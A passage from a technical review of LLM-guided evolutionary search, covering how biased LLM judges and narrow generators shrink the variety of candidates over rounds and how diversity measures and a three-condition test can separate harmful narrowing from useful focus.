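| Tractability | −0.44 to −0.28 | −0.42 to −0.29 |
| Novelty | −0.22 to 0.12 | 0.36 to 0.51 |

The models rated novelty well enough to predict the researchers' choices, but gave it almost no weight in their own choices. This looks more like indifference to novelty than a preference for the familiar. Either would have a similar effect in a search, because unusual proposals would get less credit than experts would give them.

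The models also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question that had prompted it, despite instructions not to. On the 18 pairs in which both proposals answered the same question, hiding the question raised the accuracy of five leading models by an average of 17 percentage points. The figure is rough because there were so few pairs, but it is relevant to search, where all candidates respond to the same task. A judge that sees the task description may reward the most literal response to it.

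### Why a small preference grows in a search

When an evaluator judges candidates only once, a slight preference for familiar ones changes a few close decisions. A search can apply the same preference in every round, to candidates that earlier rounds have shaped.

Suppose a familiar family and an unusual one are equally good and each supplies half of the candidates. The evaluator keeps 55 percent of the familiar candidates and 45 percent of the unusual ones. After one round, the familiar family has 55 percent of the survivors. If the survivors become the next parents and every new candidate stays in its parent's family, the ratio of familiar to unusual candidates after t rounds is

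(0.55 / 0.45)^t

After 10 rounds, the familiar family outnumbers the unusual one 7.4 to 1 and has 88 percent of the candidates. After 20 rounds it has 98 percent, and the effective number of families has fallen from 2 to about 1.1. Random scoring errors can also shift the shares, but they don't push in the same direction every round. A real generator sometimes switches families, which slows the drift. The unusual family can still win, but only if its quality raises its survival rate by more than the 22 percent needed to offset the bias.

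*When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse* (2026) found a comparable effect in simulations with simple probability distributions, without any language models. A statistical model learned repeatedly from its own output, which a biased verifier filtered each time. When each round's data replaced the previous data, the smallest group in a mixture disappeared with samples of 100 and 300, and almost disappeared with 500. Keeping the earlier data, as an archive does, weakened the effect but didn't prevent it. In a test with many extreme values, the spread of the data stayed near its starting value of about 2.0 without the verifier but fell to about 0.24 with it.

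In *Recipes for Creativity*, Anderson, Verhoef and Zohrehvand (2026) adapted FunSearch to write recipes for the Pillsbury Bake-Off, an American cooking contest. An LLM judge scored each recipe and its accompanying story on the contest's criteria, and the search used high scorers as examples for the next recipes. Four LLM raters then rated the best recipe from each run for creativity on a five-point scale.

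Repeated search raised the judge's score from 4.00, after a single round, to 4.71, but the creativity rating stayed at about 4.1. Creativity ratings also differed little between runs of 5, 15 and 30 rounds (3.92, 3.84 and 3.93). The judge was not scoring creativity, so the search improved what the judge measured without improving another desirable quality. All the raters were language models, and one had also served as a judge during the search, so it is unknown whether people would see the same plateau. The study's two judge models also ranked 30 human entries from the contest. Both placed the real winning recipe near the top but not first, so they only partly agreed with the human judges.

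### Where stronger judges help

More capable judges are better at recognising correct answers. In the experiment by Goel and colleagues, marks from judges with 32 billion parameters or more followed accuracy more closely than those from smaller judges. With accuracy held constant, similarity also correlated less strongly with the larger judges' marks (0.35 to 0.45) than with the smaller judges' marks (0.60 to 0.65).

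Self-preference does not consistently decrease as models become more capable. In three of the four model families that Ansari and colleagues tested, the more capable model had the larger bias. Yang and colleagues found no clear relationship with capability. DeepSeek-V3-0324 was nearly neutral, with a β of 0.024, but its successor, V3.2, had a β of 0.226.

A larger judge may be a worse guide in creative work. When Anderson and colleagues replaced a 17-billion-parameter judge with an 8-billion-parameter one, the final recipes received higher ratings for overall creativity, but not for originality. They suggest that the larger judge's preferences may have differed more from those of the final raters.

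Research judgement has improved unevenly. In *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, Hall and Myers (2026) compared models' research plans with the published work of a leading political scientist. The newest models designed better studies but mostly failed to choose better questions. The *TASTE* results, which concern judging research rather than proposing it, are no more encouraging. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from October 2025, scored 56 percent, while the much newer Claude Opus 5 scored 51 percent, a difference well within the noise. Extra reasoning raised Fable 5's score from 48 to 60 percent, but no other model improved with it in both formats that Baig and colleagues tried.

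Having LLM judges compare answers on separate criteria can reduce self-preference more than asking them to explain their reasoning first. Yang and colleagues had four strongly biased judges compare two answers separately on relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity, then take a majority vote. Self-preference fell by 31.5 percent on average, and the judges remained about as good at recognising clearly better answers. Asking them to explain their reasoning before choosing sometimes increased the bias slightly.

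### Testing an evaluator before the search

A *template-swap test* can reveal some of these biases before they influence a search. The tester rewrites the same content in several templates, such as terse and detailed, or plain and confident, and has the evaluator score every version. In the equation S = Q + E, the quality Q stays the same across versions of a candidate, so any consistent difference in score must come from the error E. The bias for template t is

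b_t = average over candidates i of (S_it − S̄_i)

where S_it is candidate i's score in template t and S̄_i is its average score across all the templates.

Suppose an LLM judge grades packing programs for the quality of their method on a ten-point scale. Versions with long comments score 0.6 points above their program's average, and versions without comments score 0.6 below. If the programs' averages have a standard deviation of 0.8, this 1.2-point gap is larger than a typical difference between methods. The search could then raise scores more by adding comments than by finding a better method.

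The rewriting must not change the content. This is easy to check for code, because every version should produce the same output. With prose, a detailed version may add information, and a single LLM that rewrites everything may impose its own style on every version. Using fixed forms or several different rewriters reduces that risk. The evaluator should also score the versions separately, or compare each pair in both orders. In *TASTE*, reversing the order of two proposals changed some models' predicted probabilities by an average of up to 25 percentage points.

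Detecting a small bias requires many paired scores. Ansari and colleagues calculated, when planning their study, that about 119 pairs would give a 90 percent chance of detecting a difference of 0.3 standard deviations. Detecting a difference of 0.1 standard deviations would require roughly nine times as many, but a bias of that size could still matter after many rounds.

Swapping templates reveals preferences about presentation, but not about ideas, because changing the idea usually changes the quality too. To test for preferences about ideas, the tester can adapt Yang and colleagues' method and give the judge pairs of equally good candidates from different families. In the packing example, these could be a best-fit program and a tight-fit program that need the same number of bins on a held-out set of problems. If the judge chooses best fit much more than half the time, it favours that family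 for reasons unrelated to performance.

A person or a written rule should decide which candidates belong to different families, because automatic text similarity can be misleading. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) argued that language models give very similar answers to open-ended requests, treating similarity scores above 0.8 as a sign of convergence. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026) re-examined that evidence and found that 20 to 32 percent of answer pairs expressing different ideas also scored above 0.8, just because they answered the same request.

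Both tests can detect only biases the tester thought to include, and a search may find others. The results also apply only to the tested version of the judge. Yang and colleagues recommend repeating bias checks periodically, since a model update can change how a judge behaves.

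## Why does the search narrow, and how much of that is the evaluator's doing?

Narrowing can come from the evaluator's errors, the search loop's reuse of candidates that scored well, or the generator's biases. Searches with exact evaluators narrow too, so narrowing does not by itself show that the evaluator is wrong.

### Ten equally good families

Suppose ten equally good families each supply 10 percent of the candidates. The evaluator overrates one family and keeps 30 percent of its candidates, but only 10 percent of those from each of the others. In the next round, each family supplies candidates in proportion to its survivors.

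If each family starts with 100 candidates, the favourite has 30 survivors and the other nine have 10 each. The favourite has 30 of the 120 survivors, so it supplies 25 percent of the next round's proposals. Its ratio to all the other families combined triples every round, from 1:9 to 1:3, 1:1, 3:1 and 9:1.

Now suppose that each proposal from one of the neglected families has a 1 percent chance of producing a breakthrough, and that each round has 100 proposals. At first the family gets ten proposals per round, so its chance of a breakthrough in a round is 1 − 0.99^10, or about 9.6 percent. After four rounds it gets about one proposal per round, and the chance falls to about 1 percent.

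| Rounds completed | Favourite's share | Effective number of families | Chance of the breakthrough in the next round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 10 | 9.6% |
| 1 | 25% | 9.1 | 8.0% |
| 2 | 50% | 6.0 | 5.4% |
| 3 | 75% | 3.0 | 2.8% |
| 4 | 90% | 1.7 | 1.1% |

Running the search for longer hardly helps. The number of proposals from the neglected family falls so fast that they total only about 28 over the whole search, which gives a 25 percent chance of ever finding the breakthrough. With equal shares, the family would get 100 proposals in ten rounds and a 63 percent chance. The best-so-far rule doesn't help, because it can only keep candidates that have already been proposed.

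An accurate evaluator could produce the same table. If the favoured family did produce good early candidates three times as often, the survival rates would be the same. Even then, the neglected family might have the greater potential, because a score measures only the candidate, not what its descendants could become.

*From AI Assistant to AI Scientist* (2026) gives a possible example from a search for better reinforcement-learning algorithms. In one round, the search kept three parents with scores of 47.3, 45.2 and 44.2. Their best descendants ranked in the opposite order, with scores of 48.4, 50.6 and 52.5 respectively, so keeping only the top parent would have lost the line that led to the highest score. This is a single round chosen afterwards as an illustration, not a controlled test.

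### How success feeds itself

In the ten-family example, the only feedback is that families with more survivors produce more proposals. This can narrow the search even when the evaluator has no favourite. Suppose the search keeps ten random survivors per round and draws every new proposal from one of them. Two proposals then have a one in ten chance of sharing a parent, and so a family. On average, the chance that two proposals come from different families falls by a tenth each round, from 90 percent at the start to 31 percent after ten rounds. Biologists call this process *genetic drift*. Which family takes over is a matter of luck and would differ between runs. Keeping 100 survivors slows the process, and the figure is still 81 percent after ten rounds.

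Survivors also enter the prompt as examples, and the generator tends to stay close to the best of them. In *Prior Knowledge or Search?*, Redko, Ivanova and colleagues (2026) gave language models the values of a simple two-dimensional function at ten random points and asked which points to try next. In every case, the next proposal was closest to the best point so far, not to the most recent one.

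Designers reuse successful candidates because doing so improves results. In *Lineage Is Memory*, Yang and Shi (2026) kept the generator and evaluator fixed and varied only whether each proposal edited the original candidate or the best one so far. The candidates were prompts and short programs, scored mostly with exact checks. Across seven tasks, editing the best candidate raised held-out accuracy by 0.238 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with editing the original. Editing the best candidate still gave higher accuracy when its generator received only four failed cases per round and the generator editing the original received a summary of all of them.

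Building on a good candidate helps partly because it keeps the rules already learned, so the next round's feedback can focus on the remaining failures. In most of Yang and Shi's tasks, the starting candidate lacked rules that only the feedback revealed, which favours any method that accumulates changes. They measured accuracy but not diversity, so their experiment shows that inheriting changes helps, but not how much it narrows the search.

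Stored lessons can spread the influence of a success further than the successful candidates do. If the packing search saves the note "small gaps waste space" after a success with best fit, that note may also influence proposals from other families. The generator imitates its earlier success, and each successful imitation adds a similar note. A critic can have a similar effect, because a history full of best fit gives it more evidence for best fit than for any alternative, so it may recommend more of the same.

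Early failure can also lead a search to put less effort into an approach, which makes further failure more likely. In searches for faster GPU code, Ran and colleagues found that approaches with weak first attempts tended to receive less effort later. A search may therefore give up on a new family of approaches before it has a working version to judge.

### The generator's own preferences

The generator may also be biased towards a few designs, regardless of how the evaluator scores them. The clearest test is to remove the evaluator. In *Mutation Without Variation*, Gurkan, Stonedahl and Wilensky (2026) had language models alter a small program 300 times in a row and accepted every valid change. Each program controlled an agent moving around a grid. They compared the programs' structures by reducing each one to a skeleton that kept its loops and conditions but left out details such as whether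 the agent turned left or right.

In 87 percent of 150 such chains, the language model visited fewer than 20 skeletons. A classical method that replaces a random part of the program with random code visited about 143 per chain. Many more structures were therefore available, but the language model kept returning to a few. In some chains it ended up alternating between two programs.

Small changes in the instructions had large and unpredictable effects. Chains prompted for "exploratory modifications" averaged 269 different programs and 140 skeletons, while those prompted for "a small mutation" averaged 52 programs but only 1.7 skeletons. Results also varied by model, from as few as 6 programs with a single skeleton for Claude Sonnet 4 to up to 301 programs and 225 skeletons for GPT-5 Mini with reasoning. Gurkan and colleagues tested each model with only four prompts and did not repeat the runs,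 so the ranking of models is uncertain. They also compared only the programs' structure, and two programs with the same skeleton can act differently.

Redko and colleagues found a similar pattern when they asked models for GPU programs suited to ten different input sizes, without showing them any scores. For matrix multiplication, three parameter values covered up to 78 percent of the programs, whatever the input size. Telling the models to pay attention to the size made no measurable difference. The programs still worked, but a fixed choice of parameters made them up to 1.76 times slower than the best choice for that size.

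Much of this habit comes from *post-training*, the stages that turn a model trained on raw text into an assistant. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, traced it through 13 published versions of Olmo 3, a 7-billion-parameter model whose developers released its training data and intermediate versions. Each version wrote 16 independent answers to every prompt in 15 tasks. They measured how much the answers differed in meaning and compared this with the differences among the base model's answers.

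Two versions, Think and Instruct, went through the same three training stages with different data. They first imitated example answers, then learned from pairs of better and worse answers, and then went through reinforcement learning. A third group, RL-Zero, had only reinforcement learning. The changes below are percentages of the base model's diversity.

| Version | Imitation | Preference pairs | Reinforcement learning | Diversity retained |
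|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | Not used | Not used | −7 | 93% |

Think lost most of its diversity by imitating reasoning written by only two other models. Instruct's examples came from more sources, and in some tasks, including summarisation, its largest loss as a share of the diversity it still had came later in training. The comparison doesn't fully isolate the effect of the data, because Instruct's training started from the version of Think that had already been through the imitation stage.

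Karouzos and colleagues also used the *Vendi score*, which measures the effective number of different answers by their similarity rather than by family labels. It fell from about 3.4 for the base model to about 1.8 for the final versions. The Think version's answers were just as uniform when they stopped it from writing out its reasoning, so the cause was in the trained model rather than the answer format.

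Some of this loss was useful, because the models stopped giving a variety of wrong answers. When the team compared only correct answers, less than 10 percent of the loss remained on HumanEval, a set of programming problems, compared with 57 to 64 percent on mathematics problems and 83 percent on a test of following instructions. Training for variety alone would therefore be a mistake. RL-Zero kept most of its diversity but solved only 50 to 61 percent of a set of school mathematics problems, while Think solved 93 percent.

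The preference stage makes it harder to separate the generator from the evaluator, because the generator can learn a bias in the preference data, such as typicality bias. Replacing the evaluator in the search would not remove that bias. However, the imitation stage needs no evaluator, and it accounted for most of the loss in both Think and Instruct.

A narrow generator is not inevitable. Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, compared models' programs with human solutions to the same coding problems. Their measure is

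R = C_model / C_human

where C is the average similarity between two independent solutions. R is above 1 when the model's solutions are more alike than people's, and below 1 when they are more varied. Four models started between 0.74 and 1.64, so some were narrower than people and others were more varied. Training on human solutions moved the typical value towards 1 from both directions. A search may need more variety than people usually show, but the result does suggest that a generator's habits can change with its training data.

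### What a selector can do about a narrow generator

*From Hand-Crafted to LLM-Based Variation Operators in Metaheuristics* (2026), a tutorial on LLM-guided search, points out that selection can only act on candidates the generator has produced. In *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery*, Bisht, Kumar and colleagues (2026) likewise argue that a critic reorders the generator's ideas but does not make the missing ones more likely. They also report that 12 leading models from four providers converged on similar scientific hypotheses, so changing the provider may not bring many new ideas.

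The argument is strongest for a single round. Over many rounds, selection changes the parents in the prompt, so the generator may build on a rare candidate. But a candidate must appear at least once before it can be selected. If each proposal has a one in 10,000 chance of belonging to a particular family, a search with 1,000 independent proposals has only about a 10 percent chance of producing a member of that family, however good the evaluator is.

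### Narrowing with exact evaluators

*Greedy Is a Strong Default* (Li, 2026) tested whether a more exploratory selection rule would lead an LLM-guided search to different solutions. Claude Opus 4.6 tuned machine-learning systems on four tasks, and the evaluator measured how well each system predicted data it had not been trained on. The final test used held-out data.

The most detailed comparison tuned 12 settings of XGBoost, a method that combines many decision trees, to predict income from census records. The *greedy* version of the search accepted only improvements. *Simulated annealing* sometimes accepted a worse candidate to escape a dead end. Another version ran three agents in parallel with instructions to search different regions, and two more added OpenAI's Codex as a second model. The score is the AUC, the probability that the system ranks a random positive case above a random negative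 one.

| Search | Average AUC | Evaluations |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 0.9314 | about 13 |
| Simulated annealing | 0.9313 | about 28 |
| Parallel agents | 0.9313 | about 33 |
| Opus with advice from Codex | 0.9312 | about 15 |
| Codex making the decisions | 0.9306 | about 15 |

The first round produced most of the improvement. All nine runs that used Opus alone ended with similar settings, such as trees five to seven levels deep. CMA-ES, a classical optimiser that uses no language model, ended with trees eight levels deep and other unusual settings that none of the agents reached. It scored 0.9317, the same as the best greedy run.

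Li attributes the result to the generator's knowledge of good settings. If all its proposals fall in a region with one peak, a rule for escaping local peaks doesn't help. That fits the data, but the test of the selection rule was weak because simulated annealing rarely accepted a worse candidate and so behaved much like the greedy version. Each version also had only three runs, too few to detect differences smaller than about 0.005. The narrow search did not measurably worsen the outcome here, since CMA-ES found a very different solution but not a clearly better one.

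Agreement between runs doesn't always come from the generator's habits. In another of Li's tasks, which tuned the training of a small language model, all three runs settled on the same unusual ratio between two settings. A classical optimiser independently found the same ratio, so the agents probably agreed because it was good.

Redko and colleagues asked models to minimise functions without telling them what the functions were, which left the models little subject knowledge to use. The models saw only the permitted range and the function's exact value at each earlier guess, and had 50 guesses per function. The table compares the average of three models with CMA-ES. *Coverage* is the share of the permitted range that the guesses explored.

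| Functions | LLM coverage | CMA-ES coverage | LLM wins to CMA-ES wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random formulas, 2 variables | 35% | 45% | 82 to 18 |
| Physical systems, 2 variables | 22% | 71% | 40 to 60 |
| Standard benchmark, 2 variables | 26% | 37% | 26 to 22 |
| Standard benchmark, 5 variables | 20% | 41% | 13 to 35 |

The random formulas had many low points, so following a promising direction to the nearest one was enough. The physical systems had isolated low points, which the models often missed because they searched so little of the range. Coverage varied, however, with DeepSeek-V4-Pro covering 71 percent of the range on the random formulas but only 14 percent on the physical systems.

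Evaluator error could not have caused this narrowing, because every value was correct. A preference for textbook solutions is also an unlikely cause, because the models weren't told what problem they were solving. Redko and colleagues suggest that the models followed a general tendency to refine the best result so far. The generator's preferences and the reuse of success may be hard to separate in practice, because the generator may prefer to reuse what has already succeeded.

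Feedback can also work badly when the generator lacks experience with the material. In the same study, models revised GPU programs over five rounds in either CUDA, a common GPU programming language, or TVM IR, a much rarer one. With one model, gpt-oss-120b, the share of correct programs on the harder small-sized problems rose from 33 to 44 percent in CUDA but fell from 65 to 35 percent in TVM IR. Familiarity may explain the difference, but the two tasks also had different starting programs and instructions.

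Searches have also narrowed elsewhere when the scores were reliable. Ran and colleagues found support for harmful narrowing in 78.3 percent of 161 runs, which included tasks scored by measured running time or exactly computed error.

### Narrowing in groups of agents

Some systems have several LLM agents discuss an idea before they propose it. This discussion can narrow the search, even when the agents have different roles.

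In *Diversity Collapse in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Chen, Tong and colleagues (2026) collected more than 10,000 research proposals on 20 topics. They ran 50 separate discussions per topic in each setting, with most agents using the same model, DeepSeek-V3. No evaluator chose which proposals would shape later discussions, so any narrowing came from the model and from the agents' influence on one another.

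Groups of agents in the role of early-career researchers had a Vendi diversity score of 8.08. Groups of experts from different fields scored 4.65, although an LLM judge graded their proposals slightly higher for quality (8.50 against 7.88 out of 10). Chen and colleagues attribute the lower diversity to the combination of expertise and hierarchy rather than to seniority alone, because when the agents talked as equals, those in senior roles produced more varied proposals than those in junior roles.

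As groups grew from three to seven agents, their total Vendi score, a measure of variety, rose only from about 3.1 to 3.3, while the score per agent fell from 1.03 to 0.47. Variety started higher when the agents wrote down their ideas independently before the discussion.

The study concludes that the structure of the interaction matters more than the limits of the model. Its results with GPT-5.1 weaken that conclusion, because those agents stayed within a narrow range across the roles and discussion formats tested. The format can make a model's output less varied than it could be, but changing the format can't be relied on to add variety when the model's own range is narrow.

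### Telling the causes apart

A simple equation shows how the causes combine. Let s_f be family f's share of the proposals in one round and s′_f its share in the next:

s′_f = (1 − m) · s_f k_f / Σ_j s_j k_j + m · g_f

The evaluator's influence is measured by k_f, the fraction of family f's candidates that survive. The generator's own bias is g_f, the share of proposals it would give family f if it had no parents to work from. A fraction m of proposals don't depend on the parent and are spread across families according to g_f. The rest stay in the parent's family, which is how the loop reuses its successes. The ten-family example is the case where m = 0.

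Suppose the evaluator treats all ten families equally, but the generator would give 60 percent of its proposals to one favourite. If m is 0.2, the favourite's share rises from 10 percent to 20, 28, 34 and 40 percent over four rounds, and eventually approaches 60. These shares would look much like those produced by a biased evaluator.

Suppose instead that the evaluator has the threefold bias from the original example and the generator falls back evenly on all ten families. With the same m, the favourite levels off at about 73 percent. Changing one part of the search would have a different effect under each cause.

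| Change to the search | If the evaluator's bias is the main cause | If reuse of success is the main cause | If the generator's habits are the main cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use an evaluator with different biases | A different family takes over | One family still takes over, but it varies between runs | The same families stay common |
| Remove parents and examples from the prompt | Proposals stay varied, though the evaluator still picks its favourite | Proposals stay varied | Proposals are narrow from the first round |
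| Use a different generator | The same family takes over | One family still takes over, but it varies between runs | Different families become common |

Researchers have made parts of these comparisons. *Janus* (2026) changed the evaluator in searches where full tests are resource-intensive and an evaluator that uses fewer resources decides which candidates get one. When this evaluator could not improve during the search, final performance was 5 to 34 percent lower across two tasks. This shows that the evaluator affects the result, but not whether it changes the number of families.

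Changes to the prompt have had mixed results. In *LLM-Guided Evolutionary Search for Constraint Model Reformulation to Improve Solver Efficiency* (2026), a search for faster ways to state logic and scheduling problems did 1.30 times better when its prompts contained varied past attempts than when they contained only the five best. But most of that advantage came from one kind of problem, and independent sampling from a fixed prompt with no past attempts had the highest median result. Wording had a much larger effect on variety in the experiments by Gurkan and colleagues, but those did not include an evaluator.

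The evidence on changing the generator is more direct. In *Automating Parent Selection Configuration in Genetic Programming with Agentic AI* (2026), four models each made 126 choices of a method for selecting parents. Three chose tournament selection, a standard method, every time. The fourth, GPT-5 mini, chose a newer method called ε-lexicase selection 86 percent of the time. All four chose narrowly, but they did not all favour the same method, as we would expect if the narrowing came from the generator's habits.

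In *What Makes an LLM a Good Optimizer?*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran complete searches with 15 different models as the generator on eight tasks, keeping the starting candidates, selection rule and evaluator the same for each task. Models that solved a task about equally well on the first try could follow very different paths afterwards. The successful ones gradually concentrated on a small region and made frequent small improvements, while the novelty of a model's candidates did not predict its final score. The generator therefore affects how far a search narrows, and a narrower search may work better. The models were old, including GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, and current ones may behave differently.

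None of these studies both changed the evaluator's bias alone and counted the families in each round, so the evaluator's share of the narrowing is still unknown. A direct test would run the same generator with two evaluators that favour different families, and repeat each search several times with and without parents in the prompt. The evaluator's bias would be the likely cause if the dominant family changed with the evaluator. If the same family won under both, the generator would be the first thing to examine.

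## How can one tell harmful narrowing from useful focus?

A search that puts nearly all its proposals into one family may be stuck, or it may be refining the best idea available. The archive looks much the same in both cases. Telling them apart requires a measure of how much the ideas vary, rather than the wording, and something outside the search to compare its result with.

### Four measures of variety

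The most common measure is the average distance between candidates. A neural network turns each candidate's text into a list of numbers, called an *embedding*, so that similar texts get similar numbers. For n candidates, the average is

D = 2 / (n(n − 1)) · Σ_{i<j} d(i, j)

where d(i, j) is the distance between the embeddings of candidates i and j. *Towards Diverse Scientific Hypothesis Search with Large Language Models* (2026), which searches for equations, reports the variety of its programs in this way.

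The average distance, D, responds only weakly to the number of families. Suppose two candidates are at distance 0 if they share a family and at distance 1 if they don't. In a large set, D is then close to 1 − Σ p², where p is each family's share. Ten equal families give 0.90, and fifty give only 0.98. Su, Wegmann and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings*, compared 21 embedding-based measures on datasets that differed only in the number of groups, only in how evenly the items were spread among them, or only in how far apart the groups lay. Several measures beat the average distance on all three. A measure that first links the embeddings into a graph did best overall.

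The Vendi score, which Karouzos and colleagues used to compare versions of Olmo 3, has this formula:

VS = exp(−Σ λ ln λ)

The λ are the eigenvalues of K/n, where K is the table of similarities between every pair of candidates, with 1 for a candidate compared with itself. They sum to 1 and take the place of the family shares in the effective number of families. The score runs from 1, when all candidates are identical, to n, when no two have anything in common. *The Vendi Score* (2022) took the idea from ecology, where the exponential of the entropy measures the effective number of species in a habitat.

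If similarity is 1 within a family and 0 between families, the eigenvalues equal the family shares, and the Vendi score equals the effective number of families. The two differ when similarity can take values between 0 and 1. *Cousins Of The Vendi Score* (2023) explains that the ecologists' formulas require each species' share and ignore how similar the species are. The Vendi score needs no labels and is lower for two similar candidates than for two unrelated ones, but it depends entirely on the similarity function.

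The fourth measure is *coverage*. The designer chooses some features of a candidate and divides them into a grid. Coverage is the share of cells that hold at least one candidate, so a cell with one candidate counts as much as a cell with a thousand. In an archive that never empties a cell, coverage can't fall, even if the search has stopped visiting most of the cells.

### Different text, same idea

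Five one-line priority functions for the packing search show how much these measures' results can differ. In each, `item` is the size of the new item and `bins` lists the free space in every bin that has room for it. The last column shows where an item of size 30 goes when the open bins have 60, 40 and 75 units free.

| Program | Code | Chosen bin |
|---|---|---|
| A | `return -(bins - item)` | 40 |
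| B | `return item - bins` | 40 |
| C | `return 1 / (bins - item + 1)` | 40 |
| D | `return np.exp(-bins)` | 40 |
| E | `return (bins - item)` | 75 |

Programs A to D are all best fit, since each gives the highest priority to the fullest bin. Program E always picks the emptiest bin.

To compare the text of programs, Ran and colleagues break each one into tokens (names, numbers and symbols) and list every run of five consecutive tokens. A program with fewer than five tokens, such as B, counts as a single run. The distance between two programs is 1 minus the fraction of their distinct runs that appear in both. A, B, C and D have no runs in common, so the distance between any two of them is 1, the maximum. A and E share one run out of four, so their distance is 0.75. By this measure, A is closer to E, which does the opposite, than to any program that makes the same choices as A.

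| Measure | A to D | A to E |
|---|---|---|
| Average distance between texts | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| Vendi score, similarity of texts | 4.0 | 4.9 |
| Vendi score, 1 if two programs always choose the same bin, otherwise 0 | 1.0 | 1.65 |
| Effective number of families | 1.0 | 1.65 |
| Coverage of a grid of program lengths (4–5, 6–7, 8–9 and 10–11 tokens) | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| Coverage of a grid of choices (fullest, middle or emptiest bin) | 1 of 3 | 2 of 3 |

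Adding the only new idea lowers the average distance between programs. The grid of program lengths is already full when all the programs share a single idea, and whether the Vendi score is right depends on the similarity function. Measures based on what the programs do give the sensible answer.

Embeddings capture more than shared runs of tokens, but they often fail to reflect which algorithm a program uses. Jangra and Muresan (2026), in *DivAlgo*, compared a leading code-embedding model with six LLM judges that rated whether two correct programs used different algorithms. Agreement was 0.69, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Training the model on about 14,000 labelled pairs raised agreement to only 0.73, while the judges agreed with one another at about 0.85. *Scaling the Scaling Logic* (2026) found code embeddings unreliable on programs in different styles.

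Jangra and Muresan then used the trained model to calculate Vendi scores. Human solutions to the same problem scored 14.27 on average, and 50 solutions from the most varied of 24 models scored 4.84. Some of this gap may come from style, because many people wrote the human solutions, while each set of model solutions came from a single model.

The alternative is to label ideas directly. *MARTI-MARS²* (2026) has an LLM group working programs that implement the same algorithm, then counts the groups. Labels based on the generator's own account are weaker. *Harmony Harness* (2026), which evolves the software around LLM agents, searches the generator's descriptions of its edits for keywords. It treats the result as an upper bound on the number of mechanisms tried, and its text-based distances likewise, because rewording an idea makes it look new on both measures.

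Family labels can also overstate variety, because molecules with different core structures can come from the same strategy. PiEvo, one of the optimisers that Ran and colleagues tested on molecules, finished with about 31 effective core structures among its best 50 molecules, far more than the other optimisers. But in the run they examined closely, 90 percent of the last 1,000 attempts followed a single strategy, building molecules around a large ring. That run's best score stopped improving after about a quarter of the budget.

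### A test with three conditions

Ran and colleagues combine a count of families with two facts about performance. A run shows *strong support* for harmful narrowing if it meets three conditions:

- its best candidates belong to few families
- its best score reaches a plateau with at least 30 percent of the budget left
- its final result is well short of a known better solution

*Limited support* generally means a large gap plus one of the other two conditions. Without that gap, narrowing does not count as harmful under this test, however extreme it is.

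They applied the test to three tasks. In the molecule task, the search maximises a sum of five parts, each between 0 and 1: ease of synthesis, drug-likeness, activity against one protein and lack of activity against two others. In the network task, the search picks a few nodes whose average state tracks the average of the whole network. The network used is a student residence's social network with 217 nodes. In the third task, the search writes GPU programs for four operations that language models use when generating text.

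| | Molecules | Network | GPU programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| What they counted | Core structures in the best 50 molecules | Nodes used in the best 50 selections | Approaches among the fastest 10 programs |
| Few families | Effective number at most 3 | Effective number at most 31.9 | Effective number at most 2 |
| Plateau | Later gains total at most 0.01 | Later gains cut the error by at most 1% | Later gains close at most 10% of the remaining gap to an expert's program |
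| Large gap | Best score under 4.3, when the best known is 4.699 | At least twice the error of a published solution | At least twice as slow as the expert's program |

The main optimiser was ExLLM, an evolutionary search that keeps a running summary of its experience. It ran with GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Qwen3.5-35B, and with the older GPT-4o for comparison. PiEvo, which keeps an explicit list of design principles, also ran on all three tasks, and two other optimisers ran on molecules.

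Of the 161 runs, 78.3 percent have support for harmful narrowing at either level, including 55.3 percent with strong support. The GPU row below is these totals minus the other two tasks.

| Task | Runs | Strong support | Limited support | Not established |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Molecules | 40 | 23 | 13 | 4 |
| Network | 25 | 13 | 6 | 6 |
| GPU programs | 96 | 53 | 18 | 25 |
| Total | 161 | 89 | 37 | 35 |

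The lower percentage is the better estimate of harmful narrowing, because a run can receive limited support by stalling far from the reference without narrowing. On the network task, four of Qwen's five runs received limited support even though its selections still drew on about 99 effective nodes on average. Neither percentage describes LLM-guided searches in general, because every task had a much better solution that was already known.

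The tasks also used different kinds of scores. The GPU and network tasks, which made up 121 of the 161 runs, used measured speeds and exactly computed errors. These runs had no learned evaluator, so most of the evidence concerns the loop and the generator. In the molecule task, which made up the other 40 runs, formulas give the ease of synthesis and drug-likeness, but the three protein activities are predicted probabilities, which trained classifiers normally supply in this benchmark. The "better" molecule is therefore better according to the same predictors, and nobody knows whether it would be better in a laboratory.

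### Many programs, one approach

The GPU results show most clearly that programs can differ in their text while sharing a single idea. With the four main models, the ten fastest programs at the end of a run used only 1.03 to 1.14 effective approaches on average, so nearly all of them divided up the computation in the same way. The average distance between the programs' texts was still 0.55 to 0.72 for three of the models, though it fell to 0.31 for Sonnet.

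In 64 of these 80 runs, the search ended with at most two effective approaches and a program at least twice as slow as the expert's. In 48 of those 64, it had also reached a plateau with at least 30 percent of the budget left. The second count ranged from 5 of 20 runs on one operation to 19 of 20 on another.

Results for molecules were similar. With the same four models, the effective number of core structures fell from about 40 at the start to between 1.2 and 2.6. GPT-4o was an extreme case. 83 percent of its proposals were not repeats, compared with 12 to 34 percent for the newer models, but the effective number of core structures among its best 50 molecules was 1.06.

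Having few approaches did not by itself predict a bad result. On one of the GPU operations, Sonnet's runs ended with 1.2 effective approaches and programs that took 24 percent less time than the expert's. GPT-5.4's runs ended with 1.0 effective approach and programs that took 28 times as long as the expert's. Sonnet's runs had settled on a much better approach.

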